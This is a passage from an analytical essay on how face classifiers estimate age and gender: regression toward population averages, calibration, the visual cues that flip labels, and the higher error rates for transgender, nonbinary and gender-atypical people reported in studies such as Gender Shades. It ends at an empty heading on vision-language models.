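Age estimates depend on the population in a similar way. Suppose a face suggests an age of 50, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and the population has a mean age of 30 with a standard deviation of 12. If both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of 50 and 30. The weight on the face is

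12² / (12² + 4²) = 144 / 160 = 0.9

and the estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48. This population has about three times as many 46-year-olds as 54-year-olds, so someone who looks 50 is more likely to be a little younger than a little older. In a population with a mean age of 70 and the same spread, the estimate for the same face is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52.

A worse photograph pulls the estimate closer to the population average. If the photograph is so blurred that the face alone indicates an age of 50 with a standard deviation of 12 years, that age and the population average each get a weight of 0.5, and the estimate in the younger population drops to 40.

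With the clear pictures, 60-year-olds in the younger population would get an average estimate of 57, and 20-year-olds would get 21. The estimates would have 90 percent of the variance of the real ages. Athar and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned their model on public datasets. On AgeDB, a celebrity collection, it overestimated people under 20 by an average of 4.8 years and underestimated those 60 and over by 3.7, although these errors almost cancelled out over the whole collection. The variance of its estimates was between 82 and 98 percent of that of the real ages in every dataset they list except one, where a single mislabelled picture distorted the figure. The pull described here does not explain all of this. On the Indian records, for example, the training data stopped at age 75, so the model had little room to overestimate the ages of the oldest people.

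This pull minimizes the average squared error over the whole population. But the program pulls towards the average of the people it was trained on, who may not resemble the people it is used on. If a developer trains it on the younger population and a retirement home uses it on the older one, it will still estimate 48 when the best estimate is 52. Rothe and colleagues saw this effect of training data when they ran a model trained on MORPH's mug shots on a different collection of faces. Its estimates clustered around two ages, much like the ages in MORPH, whereas the estimates of a model trained on the new collection followed that collection's ages.

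### Confidence scores and calibration

Some programs present the score as a "confidence". The formula that produces it only makes the scores add up to one, so a developer has to check separately whether 97 of 100 people with a score of 0.97 really have the predicted label. If the shares match the scores at every level, the scores are calibrated. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes the condition as

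P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r, for every score r

where Y = 1 means that the person has the attribute in question. Many networks do not meet this condition straight after training, and developers then correct the scores with additional labelled examples.

Calibrated scores can still be uninformative. Ushio and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the base rate is calibrated. In a town where 52 percent of residents are women, a program that returns 0.52 for every face has perfectly calibrated scores, but they don't help distinguish women from men. Calibration also applies only to the population and labels the developer used. A score of 0.97 that is right for the first group of 1,000 people is far too high for the second, in which 700 are women.

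In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Clarifai, on 400 photographs from the web, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Amazon's guidance recommends a confidence threshold of 99 percent for sensitive uses. Among the 100 pictures of males with Down syndrome, Rekognition gave the right gender with at least that much confidence for 66 and the wrong one for about 5. Roughly 7 percent of the answers that met the threshold were therefore wrong, whereas calibrated scores would allow no more than about 1 percent. The sample is small, but a user who relied on the threshold would have had no warning of these mistakes.

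Better calibration would not necessarily give each person the right probability, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that 97 percent of people with a score of 0.97 are women, but only 80 percent of those who also have a crew cut and play rugby. It is then unclear whether an operator should use 97 or 80 percent for a rugby player with a crew cut. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu argues that calibration within one chosen group does not solve it. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, since one possible group consists of everyone the predictor gets wrong.

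In the first example, the "woman" score is calibrated for the 1,000 people together, but not within any of the three genders. The 970 women and the ten nonbinary people all have a score of 0.97, although the share of women is 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets and users can choose one calibrated on the sets they care about. This seems right for an advertiser who wants to know how many women passed a billboard last week, but it doesn't help the woman with the crew cut, who wants the answer to be right about her. A developer also can't make the scores calibrated among nonbinary people without knowing who is nonbinary, which the picture doesn't show.

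### Signals that people do not notice

One objection is that software can find things in pictures that people cannot see, so it may not be limited to appearance. In the best-known example, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. They used photographs from 284,335 patients and tested the networks on two other groups. Given photographs from a randomly chosen man and woman, their model identified which was which 97 percent of the time. Its age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average in the larger test group, compared with 7.1 years if it had guessed the group's average age for everyone. The result for gender surprised eye doctors, who knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's by looking.

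These results rule out a narrow version of the argument, in which "appearance" means what people notice. The input x has to include everything in the pixels, such as faint differences in brightness and details of the background. Dong and Wang cite a finding by Meister and colleagues that background colours can help predict gender even after the person is removed from the image.

The argument still holds with this wider meaning of appearance. Two patients with the same retinal photograph would get the same answer, which would still reflect how often each label goes with such photographs. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinal photographs have, on average, higher green and blue intensities and a more oval optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In young adults, a simple statistical model using such features ranked a pair of one man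 and one woman correctly 78 percent of the time. These are differences between averages, so some men have a more oval disc than some women.

Performance also depends on the patients, as one would expect of a statistical association. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model that identified sex correctly in 86.5 percent of test pictures from the UK Biobank, a large health study. At a London eye hospital, accuracy fell to 78.6 percent overall, with 85.4 percent for eyes with a healthy fovea, the centre of the retina, and 69.4 percent for eyes with disease there. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a mixed group of clinic patients. Their model ranked a man and a woman correctly in 80 percent of pairs, and its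 average age error was 6.3 years.

It is also unclear which attribute the retinal models predict. The UK Biobank took gender from a central health registry, but some participants updated the entry themselves, so the labels may mix recorded and self-reported gender. For one test picture, where the participant's genetic sex differed from the reported sex, Korot and colleagues' model predicted the genetic sex, which their scoring counted as an error. The model might be detecting a bodily trait linked to chromosomes, but a single case is very weak evidence because the model was wrong about one picture in seven.

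Software can also guess ages better than people. On MORPH, the best model by Rothe and colleagues was off by 2.7 years on average, compared with 6.3 years for human workers in an earlier study. Some of this advantage probably comes from training on more than 4,000 other MORPH pictures, from which the model could learn the typical ages of people in that collection. But even if the whole advantage came from better use of wrinkles and skin texture, the model would still be estimating how old people with such faces usually are, so it could not tell a 30-year-old from a 33-year-old if their pictures were the same.

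### What 98 percent accuracy leaves out

Another objection is that a program that is 98 percent accurate must know something about the people it classifies, since most people would say that a friend who is right 98 percent of the time knows people's genders.

A method can be highly accurate without using any information about individuals. At a clinic where 98 percent of the nurses are women, a clerk who enters "female" for every nurse will be right 98 percent of the time. A good face classifier, unlike the clerk, does use information about the person. But it makes the same kind of mistake, because it misclassifies people whose gender or age differs from that of most people who look like them.

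Suppose 9,600 of 10,000 people look the way others expect of their gender, and 400 do not:

| Appearance for their gender | People | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,600 | 48 | 0.5% |
| Atypical | 400 | 152 | 38% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The program correctly classifies 98 percent of all these people, but only 62 percent of those with an atypical appearance. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the people whom classifiers generally miscategorize include those with nonconforming gender expression, whether or not they are transgender. A transgender man with a beard may well be in the first row of the table, and a woman with a crew cut in the second.

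The numbers in the table are invented, but tests show errors concentrating in a similar way. In Rondina and colleagues' test, all the males with Down syndrome whom the programs labelled female were children or adolescents. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used faces from an image generator and found that InsightFace labelled 85 percent of "happy" female faces as female but only 28 percent of "unhappy" ones. For DeepFace, the figures were 69 and 11 percent. The faces did not show real people, and "female" and "unhappy" were only instructions to the generator, which may have drawn unhappy women with more masculine features. Either way, a change unrelated to anyone's gender reversed most of the answers.

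Extreme age errors also often involve unusual faces, though poor pictures and wrong labels cause some of them. Athar and colleagues' model had an average error of about four years on AgeDB, but it estimated the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss to be 45 in a photograph taken when he was 95.

Such mistakes tend to happen to the same people. If each use of a gender classifier carried an independent 2 percent risk of error, someone who used it 50 times could expect one wrong answer. In practice, the features that cause an error are usually still there days later, so most people would never get a wrong answer and a few would get one almost every time.

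## Visual cues that change a gender prediction

A classifier that labels a woman "male" because of her crew cut may label her "female" once her hair has grown out. Researchers study this by changing, hiding or isolating one feature at a time and checking how many labels change.

Some of these cues belong to the body, such as the shape of the jaw. Others are choices, such as a haircut or lipstick. The rest depend on how the picture was taken, including the light, angle, sharpness and whatever else is in the frame. A picture doesn't always show which kind of cue it contains. A shadow on the chin can look like stubble, and a plucked eyebrow looks like a naturally thin one.

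### Faces without hair or makeup

People rarely need hair or makeup to tell men's faces from women's. Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993) found in *Sex discrimination* that people were almost always right about photographs with few such cues. Burton, Bruce and Dench found in *What's the difference between men and women?* that people were right 96 percent of the time about photographs of adults in swimming caps.

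Bruce and colleagues also showed people laser scans of heads, which record the shape of a face but not its eyebrows or skin texture. People were considerably less accurate with the scans than with photographs in which hair was covered and eyes were closed, but they stayed fairly accurate with scans in three-quarter view, where the shape is easiest to see. On average, the men had a more protruding nose and brow and a more prominent chin and jaw, and altering the nose or chin of a scan changed how masculine or feminine it looked. People also did worse with upside-down photographs and with negatives. A negative reverses the shading but keeps every outline, so people probably work out some of the shape from the shading. According to a student paper by Haseltine, covering the eyes and eyebrows affected people's answers most.

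Another cue is how much the eyes and lips contrast with the surrounding skin. *The role of pigmentation in face perception* reports that this contrast is greater in women than in men, and that people use the difference when they judge a face. The psychologist Richard Russell demonstrated the effect with two copies of one androgynous face. He darkened the skin in one and lightened it in the other, but left the eyes and lips unchanged. Many people see the darker copy as a man and the lighter one as a woman, according to Macmillan Learning's *Our Perception of Sex*. Makeup can also increase this contrast, since cosmetics typically darken the eyes and lips (Russell, 2009).

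### Early software

*SEXNET* (Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski, 1990) described one of the first uses of neural networks to predict gender from faces. One network compressed the 900 brightness values of a 30-by-30-pixel photograph into 40 numbers, and a second used those numbers to produce a score between 0 (female) and 1 (male). On 90 faces, the average error was 8.1 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for people, a difference of about three faces. Some of the network's errors resembled people's. Golomb and colleagues also noted that the task changes with fashions in makeup and hair, so a network trained on one decade's photographs may do worse on the next decade's.

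Buchala, Gale and colleagues, in *Global and Feature Based Gender Classification of Faces*, compared how well people and later software identified gender from narrow strips showing only the eyes or only the mouth. The 80 participants were right about 77 percent of the eyes and 75 percent of the mouths, and the programs about 80 to 86 percent of both. For most sets of eyes, a clear majority of participants was either right or wrong, and for one set only 13 percent gave the correct answer. The mouths that the programs misclassified were harder for people too. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from the face itself rather than from careless viewing.

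The software misclassified many long-haired men and short-haired women when it processed whole pictures, including hair. Adding the strips as separate inputs raised accuracy from 86.5 to about 92 percent and corrected most of these errors.

### Hair

Hair is a useful cue only if people wear it in styles expected for their gender. Buchala and colleagues cite an experiment in which including hair raised a program's accuracy from 80 to 92 percent. In their own earlier work, with more varied hairstyles, the software did better without it.

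*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested IBM's Watson classifier on portraits of members of parliament from six countries. The classifier correctly identified 92 percent of the dark-skinned women with long hair as women, but only 75 percent of those with short hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 99.5 and 90 percent. Hair may not explain the whole difference, because women with short hair may also wear less makeup or be older.

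Muthukumar and colleagues then trained other classifiers on pictures cropped so tightly that no hair was visible. These classifiers still did worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women, so hair alone does not explain that gap. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether Watson used hair, because Watson did not process the cropped pictures.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, changed the hair itself. They used an image generator to make faces in sets of eight, covering every combination of short or medium-length hair, light or dark skin, and masculine or feminine features. At first, shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine, probably because short hair and masculine features go together in the photographs the generator had learned from. They adjusted the generator to separate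 the two, and had five annotators rate each attribute of every picture in case other features had changed.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, on 5,335 pictures of synthetic faces, after removing children, teenagers and any faces that looked ambiguous or fake. Both classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. Hair length made hardly any difference for men, and skin tone had no consistent effect. Because the faces did not belong to real people, the researchers used the annotators' perception as the correct answer. An error on a short-haired woman therefore means the classifier returned "male" for a face that people still saw as female. Short hair apparently affected the classifiers more than the annotators. Some of the effect may be due to earrings, which the annotators had not rated.

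*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as a main cause of errors in gender classification, but its own experiments measure how well software recognises individuals.

One proposed remedy is to use only features that people cannot easily restyle. In *Sex Classification of Face Images using Embedded Prototype Subspace Classifiers* (2023), Hast built a classifier on the lists of numbers that face recognition software produces. Such software has to match a person before and after a haircut, so Hast argues that the numbers mostly reflect the geometry of the face. The classifier was over 98 percent accurate on several datasets, but this does not prove that it relied on geometry, because most people in such datasets probably have hair and makeup typical of their gender. Makeup also makes face recognition less accurate, so the numbers must reflect some of it.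 Classifying by geometry alone also produces errors. According to Hast, Burton and colleagues reached 94 percent accuracy using only facial measurements.

### Makeup

In 2014, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, in *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, tested how far makeup can change a label. They took pictures from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women to look like men, with two pictures of each person before and two after. The men typically covered any stubble with foundation and then made up their eyes and lips. The women made their eyes and lips less prominent and drew on thicker eyebrows, moustaches or beards. Three programs then classified the pictures, cropped to the face:

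| Program | Men labelled "male", before and after | Women labelled "female", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 68%, 7% | 100%, 39% |
| AdaBoost | 78%, 30% | 53%, 9% |
| OpenBR | 55%, 15% | 72%, 47% |

The commercial software labelled 41 of the 60 pictures of men "male" before the makeup and changed 39 of those labels afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that makeup hides masculine features more easily than it creates them. The results from the commercial software and OpenBR fit this explanation, but AdaBoost's labels changed more often for the women.

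The people in the tutorials were using makeup to look like another gender, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of everyday makeup such as lipstick. The programs were also unreliable on these people before they put on makeup. OpenBR, for example, correctly classified 97 percent of the men in a standard collection but barely half of the men in the tutorials.

Ordinary makeup may still affect the prediction. Muthukumar and colleagues trained a simple network on CelebA and looked for the smallest part of each picture that would produce the same label as the whole picture. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the network learned to associate made-up lips with women because celebrities wear more makeup in photographs than most people do.

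### Light, angle and resolution

Lighting can make software detect a bodily feature that isn't there. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) combined Microsoft's and Amazon's software to detect facial hair and checked the results on pictures of clean-shaven men. The software found no facial hair in 81 of 100 pictures of white men, but in only 32 of 100 pictures of Black men. It also detected facial hair on some Black women. A little shadow or uneven pigmentation was enough to cause such errors. A gender classifier can make a similar mistake without a separate beard detector, because it works from the same pixels.

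Changing the brightness of the skin had much less effect on Watson. Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the portraits of 212 dark-skinned women in two ways. The simpler method corrected the labels of only five women, and the other corrected nine. Darkening the portraits of 296 light-skinned women made no labels wrong with the simpler method and two with the other. Two differences help reconcile these results with Russell's illusion, in which darker skin makes a face look male. The simpler method, as the formula is written, adds the same amount to the brightness of every pixel, so the lips and eyes stand out from the skin about as much as before. Russell's face was also ambiguous to begin with, whereas Watson's scores for most of the women were close to 0 or 1, so a small change was unlikely to reverse them.

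The three-quarter scans suggest that the angle of the head also matters, at least to people. SexNet needed only 30 by 30 pixels because the face filled the picture. When a person takes up a small part of a scene, an image of that size shows almost nothing of the face, so a classifier has to rely on other information.

### Backgrounds and shortcuts

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how much of this other information there is. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and took each person's gender from the captions. They then removed parts of the pictures and trained a new classifier on each altered version of the collection. The scores below show how often a classifier, given one picture of a woman and one of a man, would correctly tell which is which. Guessing would give 50 percent.

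| What remained of the picture | Pairs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4% |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The scene, with the person's shape masked | 79.6% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% |

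Colour probably helps because many of COCO's men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up, so skin fills more of the picture. Predicting gender from a list of the objects in each scene gave 75.4 percent. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women.

Such cues are shortcuts, features that correlate with the label in the training images but have little to do with its intended meaning. A classifier that has learned to associate grass with men will be right about most of COCO's footballers and wrong about a women's team. Meister and colleagues call what such a model predicts "a nearly incoherent concept". They suggest that a prediction of "female" might refer to the kind of person most likely to be holding an umbrella.

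Their results show that shortcuts exist, but not that an ordinary classifier relies on them when the person is clearly visible, because the classifiers trained on masked pictures had only the scene to learn from. Adding the background back to pictures of a visible person improved the result by less than one point. Classifiers given pictures with the person visible were also more confident about people in less stereotypical settings, such as a woman playing tennis. Shortcuts probably matter more when the person is far away, blurred or facing away. Cropping to the face removes most of the scene, but not the colour of the light.

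A more recent experiment also suggests that the person matters more than the scene. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) measures how far a model's internal processing leans towards "male" or "female". An empty kitchen and an empty construction site both scored close to zero. Inserting a man or a woman moved the score in the expected direction, and the change was concentrated on the inserted figure. But the empty scenes had nobody in them to classify, so a scene might still affect the prediction for a person who is hard to make out.

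Image generators also allow the opposite experiment, changing only the face. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses a generator to edit faces in real photographs while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. Some of the pictures therefore combine a feminine face with a masculine-looking body, or the reverse. They could show how models weigh the face against the body, but the study measures social bias, not the gender the models assign. The instructions to the generator also allow a new hairstyle, so an edit may change more than the face.

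In Rondina and colleagues' test, software that labels whole pictures gave some photographs of a single person both "Man" and "Woman" labels.

### Several pictures of one person

A classifier can assign the same person different gender labels in different photographs because of changes in hairstyle, lighting or head angle. In *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, Liu and Guo (2018) measured how often labels change, using a program trained on CelebA and 9,376 photographs of 293 people, along with videos of the same people. Their results imply that the "Male" label differed from a person's usual one in about one photograph in 1,000 and one video frame in 500. The lipstick label differed in almost a third of the photographs, so the gender label stayed stable even though the program's detection of one gendered cue varied. Among CelebA's celebrities, the "Male" label differed in about 3.5 percent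 of pictures, perhaps because those pictures vary more in styling and lighting.

Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a program that answers "male" every time never contradicts itself. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, compared the labels from three classifiers with the police records for 127,319 MORPH mug shots of 26,401 people. Added up over the four groups they studied, the results were:

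| Classifier | Photographs with a wrong label | People with at least half their photographs wrong | People with all their photographs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.2% | 249 (0.9%) | 51 |
| Amazon | 2.5% | 569 (2.2%) | 109 |
| Qiu and colleagues' own | 4.9% | 1,267 (4.8%) | 247 |

Giving each person the label that most of their photographs receive would not correct all of Microsoft's errors, because 51 people had the wrong label on every photograph. Almost 1 in 100 people had the wrong label on at least half of their photographs, though some of them probably had only two photographs, so one error was enough. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong for only about 2 in 100,000 people with five photographs each.

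*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), which is about race labels, describes how to tell random from systematic inconsistency. Random inconsistency should leave many people with a few unusually labeled photographs each, while systematic inconsistency should leave a substantial number of people with many. The mug shots seem to contain both kinds of error, and voting can remove only the random ones.

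For a video, the raw score of frame i can be written as

s_i = m + e_i

where m stands for everything the frames share, such as the jaw, the haircut and the lamp in the room, and e_i for whatever changes from frame to frame, such as motion blur. If the changes are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of σ, their contribution to the average of n frames has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging 100 frames therefore reduces it to a tenth of its size, but leaves m unchanged. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones look almost the same, so four seconds of video contain far less information than 100 separate photographs.

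Voting can also lower accuracy for some people. Suppose a classifier gives the right label in 70 percent of one woman's frames and in 30 percent of another's. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 frames will be right about 92 percent of the time for the first woman but only about 8 percent for the second.

Liu and Guo also tried combining only the frames with the most confident answers. Using the top three worked best, since adding more allowed uncertain answers to outweigh confident ones. The gain was small, from 85.6 to 86 percent across all 40 attributes. For gender, the most confident answer may come from the frame that shows a misleading haircut most clearly.

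A classifier's label can change between photographs of the same person without either label being an error. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) notes that people express gender differently in different social contexts, and that some nonbinary people do not express their identity in public. If someone looks masculine at work and feminine at a party, "male" for one photograph and "female" for the other may both match what observers would say. A majority vote across that person's photographs would then depend on whether more were taken at work or at parties.

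Averaging a classifier's predictions over photographs taken years apart reduces the effect of more visual cues than averaging over the frames of one video, because the lighting, the camera and often the hairstyle differ between the photographs. But if a woman has had the same crew cut for 20 years, averaging won't reduce its effect on the prediction.

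## Errors when perceived gender and gender identity differ

When a classifier labels a woman with a crew cut "male", most strangers might say the same about her photograph. If so, her perceived gender differs from her gender identity, and the classifier's label matches her perceived gender. If most strangers would see a woman, the classifier has misread cues that people read correctly. Better training can correct this second kind of error, but it helps much less with the first, because the photograph itself suggests the wrong answer.

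To tell these errors apart, a researcher needs to know both what gender observers perceive in a picture and what gender the person says they are. The two best-known tests of commercial gender classifiers each collected only one of these, one from people's own hashtags and the other from names, titles and appearance.

### Ten services and 2,450 Instagram photographs

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined image-analysis services sold to app developers. They first read the documentation of ten services and tried them on stock photographs. Eight had a gender classifier, each with only two labels. Seven used male and female, or M and F, while Clarifai called its classifier "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine". Three of the eight, including Microsoft's, returned a label without a score, so developers could not tell a near tie from a confident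 classification.

Many services also attach labels to a picture, such as "beard" or "woman", and score each one separately, so one picture can get contradictory labels. For example, Clarifai's classifier scored a young woman standing next to a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, and its labels included "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904.

The researchers then tested five services on people who had stated their gender. Seven acquaintances, all queer, transgender or nonbinary, suggested 24 gender terms, and the researchers chose seven that people used as Instagram hashtags. For each hashtag they collected 350 photographs from recent posts, avoiding the popular ones that favour celebrities. Each photograph had to show a single clear face, at least three-quarters visible and without heavy filters. Google's service offered only descriptive labels, which left four gender classifiers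 to score. "Male" counted as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman:

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

The other 1,050 photographs had the hashtags #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender (having no gender). Scheuerman and colleagues inferred an accuracy of 0 percent for these, rather than measuring it, because no service could return a correct answer.

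Amazon labelled 134 of the 350 trans men (38 percent) "female". CU Boulder's announcement, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, says that such systems misclassify transgender people more than a third of the time. That is true only of Amazon's results for trans men. Across both transgender groups and all four services, the error rate was 21 percent. The announcement also calls the people in the #woman and #man groups cisgender (their gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth). The researchers did not assume this, because a trans man may use #man.

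Amazon and Clarifai labelled almost the same number of trans women and trans men correctly, 533 and 537 out of 700, but Amazon did much better on trans women and much worse on trans men. In the other two groups, Amazon mislabelled more men than women, and Clarifai more women than men. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from their thresholds, with Amazon's set to label more faces "female". Moving a threshold would improve accuracy for one transgender group and reduce it for the other. IBM labelled 580 correctly, which suggests that its software was better at the task itself, at least on these photographs.

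All four services did worse on trans men than on trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training pictures of men were less varied than those of women. People may also use #transman before hormone treatment has changed their faces, which could contribute to the gap. But Microsoft also labelled a bearded trans man "female". Most strangers would presumably have seen a man, so this seems to be the software's own error. Microsoft's descriptive labels for another trans man, who had long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick, included "woman", and many strangers might also have seen a woman.

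### Hashtags and selfies as evidence

The people who posted the photographs chose the hashtags themselves, which is a major advantage over annotators' labels. But hashtags are public, and trans men who use #man or no gender hashtag are missing from the #transman group. Strangers may be more likely to see these men as men, so the error rate for trans men in general could be lower than 30 percent. The selection of photographs has the opposite effect. It lowers the measured error rate, because people choose to post clear, well-lit pictures of their faces, which security cameras rarely capture.

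Many posts also had two or more of the seven hashtags. Some people who use #transman are nonbinary, so "male" may not be right for all 350 photographs in that group. #woman, with 41 million posts at the time, is a much looser label than #transman, with about 843,000.

With 350 photographs per group, chance could shift the percentages for trans men by about five points either way. That could explain the gap between IBM and Microsoft, but not the one between Amazon and Clarifai. The published counts for Microsoft on #woman add up to 100 photographs instead of 350, which is probably a typing error. Scheuerman and colleagues did not compare skin tones. They also did not record usernames, so some people may appear more than once. They deleted the photographs afterwards to protect the people pictured, so nobody can rerun the test with newer software.

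### *Gender Shades* and the repeat test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ as they were in April and May 2017. None of the companies had published accuracy figures on the usual test collections, which consisted mostly of light-skinned people (86 percent in Adience, for example).

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for their range of skin tones. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers called the lower three types "lighter" and the upper three "darker". The classifiers mislabelled the following shares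 of each group:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp and included many darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else, so image quality cannot be the whole explanation. They also caution that skin tone itself may not be the cause, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training pictures.

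By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and a repeat of the test found far fewer errors. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell to about 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original test had not covered, mislabelled 31 percent and 22.5 percent of these women respectively, but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

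*Gender Shades* and the Instagram test are often cited together, but they measure different things. In *Gender Shades*, three annotators assigned the gender labels, and nobody asked the members of parliament how they identified. When a classifier labelled one of the women "male", it usually contradicted the gender people perceived in the same portrait, so these errors don't show how often appearance and identity differ.

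The rapid improvement supports this reading. If people can see that a portrait shows a woman, the information is in the picture, and a company can train its software to use it. The paper also explains how to rebuild the test, so the companies may have tuned their software to it. Microsoft's classifier had probably improved by the time Scheuerman and colleagues tested it, since their paper appeared more than a year after the update. It made no errors on the #woman photographs but still misclassified about 27 percent of the trans men.

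Some free programs still misclassify women's gender far more often than men's. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, DeepFace correctly labelled at least 98.5 percent of the generated male faces for every trait used in the prompts, but it mislabelled most of the female faces generated as "unhappy".

### How many people are misread

Official counts of transgender and nonbinary people are small and uncertain. Canada's 2021 census counted 59,460 transgender men and women and 41,355 nonbinary people, together 0.33 percent of the population aged 15 and over. In England and Wales, 0.5 percent of people aged 16 and over said in the 2021 census that their gender identity differed from the sex registered at birth, but the statistics office later warned that some of them may have misunderstood the question. Undercounting is also likely. Quaresmini and Zanotti consider such statistics unreliable because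 coming out can put a person at risk.

Combining Canada's shares with the error rates from Instagram gives a rough idea of who would get a wrong label among 100,000 people:

| Group | People | Error rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender men and women | 195 | 21% | 41 |
| Nonbinary people | 136 | 100% | 136 |
| Everyone else | 99,669 | 2% | 1,993 |

A transgender or nonbinary person is much more likely to be mislabelled, but more than nine in ten of the people mislabelled would be cisgender. Even if the classifier were wrong about only 0.5 percent of cisgender people, about three-quarters of the people mislabelled would still be cisgender. Mislabelled cisgender people include women with short hair and men with long hair. When Scheuerman, a man with long hair, submitted his own picture, half of the services labelled him "female", according to CU Boulder.

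An ordinary accuracy test can miss this problem because the 177 wrong labels for transgender and nonbinary people lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A company that tested its software on a random sample of Canadians would need to report results for these groups separately, but a sample of 1,000 would include only about three such people.

### Binary, fixed and bodily

Few researchers looked for these errors before 2018, partly because of how they defined the task. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) found that research on automatic gender recognition mostly treated gender as binary, fixed and determined by the body. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, Keyes argues that this research inherently excludes transgender people, particularly because it relies on physical characteristics to determine gender.

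Each of these assumptions hides a different kind of error. If a test assumes gender is binary, it labels nonbinary people as men or women, and one of the software's two possible answers about each of them is scored as correct although both are wrong. If it assumes gender is fixed, it applies one label to every photograph of a person, including those from before a transition. If it assumes gender is bodily and uses the sex assigned at birth as the label, "female" counts as the correct answer for a trans man. Amazon's software would then have scored 38 percent on the #transman photographs instead of 62 percent with the same output, and a developer who wanted a higher score would have trained it to misgender more of these men.

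Keyes reviewed academic papers, but the eight commercial classifiers also treated gender as binary. Newer tests still do this. *FaceXBench* (2025), a set of questions about faces for models that accept both pictures and text, asks for the gender of the person in a photograph and offers "Male", "Female", "Both" and "None of the above". Other work is more careful about what it measures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people in a huge collection of web pictures by "perceived binary gender", with "unclear" for those without recognizable cues, and states that these labels do not cover nonbinary gender.

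### Tests of vision-language models

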